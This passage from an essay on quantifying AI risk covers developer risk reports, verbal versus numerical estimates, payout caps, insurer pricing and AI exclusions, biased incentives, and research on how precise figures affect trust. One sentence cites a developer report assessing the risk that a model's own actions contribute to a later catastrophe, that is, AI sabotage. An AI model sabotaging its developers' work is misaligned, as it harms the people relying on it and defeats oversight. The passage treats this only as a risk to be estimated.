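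The code also requires developers to decide whether each risk is acceptable, which takes a more reliable estimate than any other use. They must define risk tiers in advance, mainly by what a model can do, and leave a safety margin for the limits of their tests. This avoids relying on a probability nobody can check. But whoever sets the tiers still has to judge how much harm a model with a given ability would cause, and the tier definitions don't include that judgement.

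Developers' published reports have the same gap. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* finds that public risk estimates, including those by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are largely limited to measuring what models can do. These measurements are inputs to a risk estimate and include neither a likelihood nor an amount of harm. For example, one of OpenAI's thresholds is whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, but it doesn't specify how many more attacks that help would cause. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) does assess risk, but in words. It describes the risk that its model's own actions would contribute to a later catastrophe as very low but not completely negligible.

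Declining to give a number is defensible here. A developer who published a probability of one in 100,000 would have no more evidence for it than Rasmussen's team had for the meteor comparison, and probably much less. But a verbal estimate such as "very low" could mean one in a thousand to one reader and one in a million to another. A developer could instead publish a wide range, with its assumptions and the strength of the knowledge behind them, so that others can challenge it. The developer need not claim that the range proves the model safe.

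*The Role of Risk Modeling* also found that all five of the industries it examined, from aviation to finance, combine probabilities with deterministic requirements, which must hold however unlikely a failure seems. The manufacturer could add such a requirement for its invoice agent. If the bank refuses to pay out more than $100,000 a month from the agent's account, the agent can't lose more than $1.2 million a year through wrong payments, and nobody has to estimate how often it errs. The paper argues that similar guarantees for advanced AI will require new kinds of systems, because developers can't yet verify what today's models will do.

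### Why insurers need more than their customers

A range that is good enough for deciding whether to buy a control may be useless for setting a premium. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies like the one with 100 AI systems, and believes that the average annual loss per company is between $670,000 and $6 million. Each company can conclude from that range that the $300,000 control is worthwhile. But if the insurer charges $2.5 million and the true average is $6 million, it loses an average of $3.5 million per policy, or $350 million a year. Selling more policies would increase the loss, because the same error affects every policy. If the insurer charges $6 million to be safe, the customers with the least risk will go elsewhere.

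Unlike somebody estimating a catastrophe, the insurer receives claims every year and can change its price in response. It mainly has to survive long enough to do so. Limiting each policy's payout to $1 million would cap the insurer's losses at $100 million a year even if all 100 customers had claims, but customers would bear any losses above their policy's limit.

Many insurers have chosen to exclude the risk instead. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. An insurer may use such a clause only because it can't tell how likely losses are, or because it fears that one faulty model would produce thousands of claims at once. An exclusion therefore doesn't imply that the insurer thinks losses are likely.

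Insurers that do cover AI can choose losses that are easier to measure. The start-up Armilla sells policies, underwritten by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses when an AI system performs worse than it did when the policy began. The insurer can test the system beforehand to see how often it makes mistakes. The insurer still has to estimate how likely the system is to get worse and how much the customer would lose, but it doesn't have to estimate the losses from everything an AI might do.

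### Who pays for a wrong figure

People who produce a risk figure often benefit from a particular answer. A vendor selling a control benefits from a high estimate of the loss it prevents, and a manager who wants to deploy an agent benefits from a low estimate of the agent's risk. A company that sells risk software gets paid whether or not its figures are accurate. The FAIR Institute's *The Risk of Mis-Quantifying Risk* quotes Jones's warning that automated software with inaccurate results "can do more harm than good by driving poor decisions", but the same page promotes Jones's buying guide and the institute's own method as the solution.

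The Reactor Safety Study suggests that such incentives do more damage to the presentation of results than to the central estimate. According to Wellock, Atomic Energy Commissioner James Ramey was attracted by the study's public relations value and wanted the comparison with everyday risks that became the executive summary. Commission leaders expected the study to confirm that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event, but Rasmussen's draft put it at one in 17,000. A written method made it harder to get the expected answer, though it didn't prevent the study from understating its uncertainty.

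Insurers have an unusual incentive to estimate risk accurately, because they lose money if a premium is too low and customers if it is too high. A company can try to create a similar incentive by basing part of its analysts' pay on the accuracy of their checkable forecasts. For advanced AI, *The Role of Risk Modeling* proposes that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Auditors could catch optimistic inputs, but they would also need the freedom to add scenarios the developer left out.

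Even a figure given in good faith can mislead if people trust it more because it looks exact. In *Show Me the Numbers* (2014), the psychologists Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer found that people took precise estimates as a sign of confidence and were more willing to rely on whoever gave them. A board might similarly trust $55,884 more than "about $60,000", although both could come from the same guesses.

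Expertise provides some protection against the influence of precise figures. *The Too-Much-Precision Effect* (Loschelder, Friese and colleagues, 2016) found that more precise opening offers in negotiations had more influence on amateurs. Moderate precision also swayed experts, but very precise offers backfired because experts doubted the competence of the person making them. A board that rarely sees AI risk figures is probably closer to the amateurs.

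Analysts sometimes leave out ranges because they fear that admitting uncertainty will lose them the board's trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), which reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC's news website, with 5,780 people in total. Adding a numerical range to a figure reduced trust only slightly, while a verbal warning that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. The experiments used news statistics such as unemployment, not company losses, but they suggest that an analyst could report "$670,000 to $6 million" instead of "$2 million" and lose little trust. The board could then see that the whole range is above the control's break-even point.
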